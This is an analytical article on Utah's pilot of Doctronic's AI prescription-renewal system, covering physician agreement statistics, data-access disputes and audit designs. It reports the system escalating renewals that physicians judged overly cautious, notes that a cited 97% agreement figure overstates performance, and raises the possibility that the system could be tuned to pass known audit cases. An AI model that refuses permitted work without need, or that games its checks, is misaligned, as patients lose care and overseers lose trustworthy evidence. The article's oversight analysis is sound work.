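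The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. State officials have said the system must show that it is consistently safe before it advances. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous as such pilots advance.

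### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still checking every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system escalated the remaining 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. The table applies these percentages to 100 typical requests.

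| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

By the physicians' standard, 25.8 of the 100 requests needed more attention. The system escalated 19.3 of those (75%) and would have renewed the other 6.5 by itself.

Overall, the AI and the first physician agreed on 84.8 of the 100 requests. That sounds high, but a system that renewed everything would have agreed on 74.2, because most requests were suitable for renewal. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

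kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each side favoured renewal, chance alone would produce agreement on about 61% of requests. Kappa is therefore (0.848 − 0.607) ÷ 0.393, or about 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The system was clearly using relevant information, but its agreement with the physicians was well short of perfect.

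The state welcomed the excess caution in a new system. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Approving more is safe only if the system can distinguish needless escalations from necessary ones. For every 100 patients, renewing half the escalated cases at random would spare about 4.3 patients an unnecessary appointment but would also renew 9.7 prescriptions that physicians thought needed more information.

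### Why 97% agreement is weaker than it looks

Doctronic has publicly cited a higher figure, 97% agreement with human doctors. This counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it.

Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91 and questioned nine. The second physician sided with the AI on six of those nine. If second physicians had reviewed all 100 and been as strict as the first, they would also have questioned nine: the three that both physicians questioned and six that the first had approved. The AI would then score 91% on either physician's opinion alone, 97% if only renewals questioned by both counted as errors, and 85% if renewals questioned by either did.

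| What counts as agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| Either physician approves | 97% |
| The first physician approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve | 85% |

A much weaker system could also reach 97% by the first method. If two physicians each questioned 17% of its renewals, and their doubts were unrelated, both would question only about 3% (0.17 × 0.17).

In Utah, the first and second physicians' doubts seem to have been related. First physicians questioned 9% of all renewals, while second physicians questioned a third of the renewals that the first had questioned. Unless knowing the first opinion influenced the second physicians, this suggests that many of the objections reflected real problems with the cases.

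State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a reasonable defence of the 91% figure, since physicians often disagree about borderline cases. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and checking a machine's recommendation exposes them to automation bias. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention kidney disease, the AI and both physicians could all wrongly approve the renewal.

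In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It said evaluators should also check whether the system misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse.

### The dispute over suspension and medical records

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending the pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

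The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. Physician approval is a good answer for the first phase but a poor one for the third, when physicians will see no more than a tenth of renewals.

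A second dispute concerned which patient data the system can access. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A full medical record also includes test results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses and hospital notes. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists facts that might appear only in the full record, such as new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. A hospital may also have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

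In an invented example, two women aged 36 ask to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list. They take the same dose, have collected it on time and give the same answers. One is ten weeks pregnant and doesn't mention it, and lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus. The system has identical data on both women, so any selection rule that uses only that data must treat them alike. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on this limit: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A stricter confidence threshold can't separate the two women, and neither can an off-distribution detector, because the pregnant woman looks like an ordinary patient.

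Asking better questions would solve part of the problem. A direct question about pregnancy would identify a woman who knows she is pregnant, but no question will reveal worsening kidney test results that a patient hasn't been told about.

The Office considered three options:

- **Option A** would require either the patient's medical record or a free video appointment before the AI could renew.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
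- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The Office recommended Option B, arguing that clinicians often renew prescriptions without a full record. Utah pharmacists can dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and doctors covering for colleagues may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. The memorandum also cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicine contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

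These are serious arguments for access, but the memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. It also accepts that past results are most informative in long-term treatment, the kind the pilot covers.

The Office's argument that a full record would add little is harder to defend. It reasoned that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests, and metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself says kidney tests are relevant. Physicians also asked for laboratory results before approving some renewals, evidently because they thought that information was missing.

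The same memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the pilot and tightening the rules for three drugs that prevent blood clots. Before renewing any of the three, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent operations and interacting medicines, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. Like the eligibility rules for IDx-DR, these requirements do not depend on the AI's confidence. The changes to the pilot listed in the state's slides for the board include better access to records and the removal of one drug.

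The state could test the value of full records by running the system twice on the same 500 patients, once with only the pharmacy data and the patient's answers and once with the full record added. The Office's position would look sound if the decision changed for only two patients, but the case for Option A would be much stronger if it changed for 40.

### What zero reported harms can show

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic has since said that there have been no adverse events. How reassuring this is depends on the number of patients. If each patient has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably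 consistent with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 250 patients in the first phase, the limit is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%.

| Patients with no harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit is much higher for a small group. If 12 of the first 250 patients had an unusual condition, zero harms among them would be consistent with a rate of up to 22%. (The shortcut 3 ÷ n is inaccurate for so few patients, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

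The calculation assumes that someone would notice every harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes that it "becomes aware" of, but not to look for them. A patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding has little reason to tell the website that renewed the prescription. If only a quarter of harms came to light, no reported harms among 250 patients would be consistent with a true rate of up to 4.8%. And because a physician approved each renewal in the first phase, zero harms would reflect the safety of the AI and the physician together, and would be little evidence of how safe the AI is alone.

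### The pilot in autumn 2026

Later figures show the system completed a much smaller share of requests than the early results might suggest. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%. The radio station KUER published the data, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, on 22 October 2026. Doctronic had given the data to the state, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained it.

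This does not necessarily contradict the earlier 72%, which may count only requests that reached a decision. Some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. The difference matters to an auditor because at least 74% of the requests ended in some other way, and a patient who gave up and went without medicine would not appear in any agreement rate.

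Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they made up at least 2% of its fewer than 600 completed renewals, broadly consistent with the 3% that neither physician approved in the first five months.

In July, physicians were still reviewing every order, but the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October, and it could be extended once, by up to a year. In November, Nonalgorithmic described the service as still operating, while ten volunteer clinicians reviewed the company's figures for the state. The clinicians' review improves on the original plan. In March, Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned in a commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), that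 no independent evaluation was planned.

Utah is expanding its use of medical AI, with new pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports that one company, Nolla Health, has permission for its AI to issue first prescriptions, including for acne. A first prescription doesn't follow an earlier clinician's decision, so the system's own judgement matters more.

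### Checking the cases that the system did not escalate

To check whether a system defers the right patients, an auditor has to review the cases it didn't escalate. Doctronic must review escalated cases every quarter, which can reveal excess caution but not unusual patients whom the system treated as ordinary. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, but that model would lack the same information as the system it checks.

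The monthly sample in the third phase does include cases that the system kept. Auditors can use it to estimate how many of the patients who needed a physician were sent to one:

share caught = rightly escalated ÷ (rightly escalated + questioned in sample ÷ fraction sampled)

Suppose the system handles 1,000 requests in a month, rightly escalates 193 and renews 720. Physicians review 10% of the renewals and question six. That implies about 60 questionable renewals in total, so the system caught about 76% of the requests it should have escalated (193 of 253).

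A small sample is much less useful for finding rare, dangerous errors. If five of 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous, a 5% sample will miss all five 77% of the time, and a 10% sample will do so 59% of the time. Charts of the weekly escalation rate, like those suggested for the sepsis alarm, could give an earlier warning of a sudden change but would not identify the patients with dangerous renewals.

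Someone outside the company should select the cases to audit. Reviewers should see the full medical record and write down their own decision before learning the AI's. Otherwise they may follow the AI's advice or miss the same facts it missed.

### Finding enough unusual patients

Auditors who sample renewals at random waste most of their effort on routine cases. They can instead review a larger share of patients with features that make a renewal risky, such as kidney disease, pregnancy or a recent hospital stay. They need hospital or insurance records to find these patients, since the system's own records may not include those features.

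Suppose 500 of 10,000 renewals are for unusual patients, and the auditors can review 500 renewals in total. The true error rate is 10% for unusual patients and 2% for the rest.

| | Random sample | Half from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual patients reviewed | 25 | 250 |
| Margin of error for their error rate | ±12 points | ±4 points |
| Other patients reviewed | 475 | 250 |
| Margin of error for their error rate | ±1.3 points | ±1.7 points |

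The second design gives a far better estimate for unusual patients and a slightly worse one for everyone else. To calculate the overall rate, auditors must weight each group by its actual share of cases: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%. Pooling the 500 reviewed cases without weighting would give 6% and make the system look much worse than it is.

Auditors should publish results for each patient group, including how often the system escalated cases and how often it wrongly renewed prescriptions. Utah's Office has said it plans to examine effects on specific patient populations as the pilot continues.

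### Planted test cases

Some dangerous combinations are so rare that auditors could wait years for a real example, but they can test the system with invented patients. The most informative design uses pairs of patients who differ in one important fact, such as the two women taking lisinopril. If the system escalates 28 of 100 ordinary requests and 31 of 100 otherwise identical requests from pregnant women, pregnancy is barely affecting its decisions, even though it escalated some of the requests it should have. Auditors should also test whether the chatbot discovers a fact that the invented patient reveals only when asked.

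The rule of three applies here too. If the system escalates all 100 requests of a kind that it should always escalate, it might still miss up to 3% of them. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 cases.

An outside team has already tested whether Doctronic could be deliberately misused and found possible weaknesses. The Office concluded that existing safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely. Planted cases would test for a different danger by checking how Doctronic handles honest patients who are not typical.

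Auditors using this method can plant only the problems they think of. Doctronic could also adjust its system to pass cases it had already seen, so auditors should keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. Identity checks and pharmacy records make it hard to create a fictional patient in the live service, so auditors would probably need a separate test version and would have to confirm that it behaves like the real one.

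### Following patients after the decision

Agreement between doctors and software is only a proxy for patient outcomes. Auditors could check hospital and pharmacy records 90 days after each request and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed through a doctor's office. People who choose an AI service may be healthier or have worse access to care, so the comparison would need to account for such differences.

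It would also need many patients. Suppose 1% of patients normally have a drug-related hospital admission within 90 days, and auditors want to detect an increase to 1.5%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the increase, they would need about 7,700 patients in each group. The Utah pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so at that rate it would take roughly a decade to fill one group.

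Auditors should also follow the patients whom the system escalated. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), these patients received a video appointment when the AI needed more information. An audit should record how long they waited, whether they attended and whether they ran out of medicine while waiting. A medically correct escalation can still harm a patient who misses a week of a drug that prevents blood clots.
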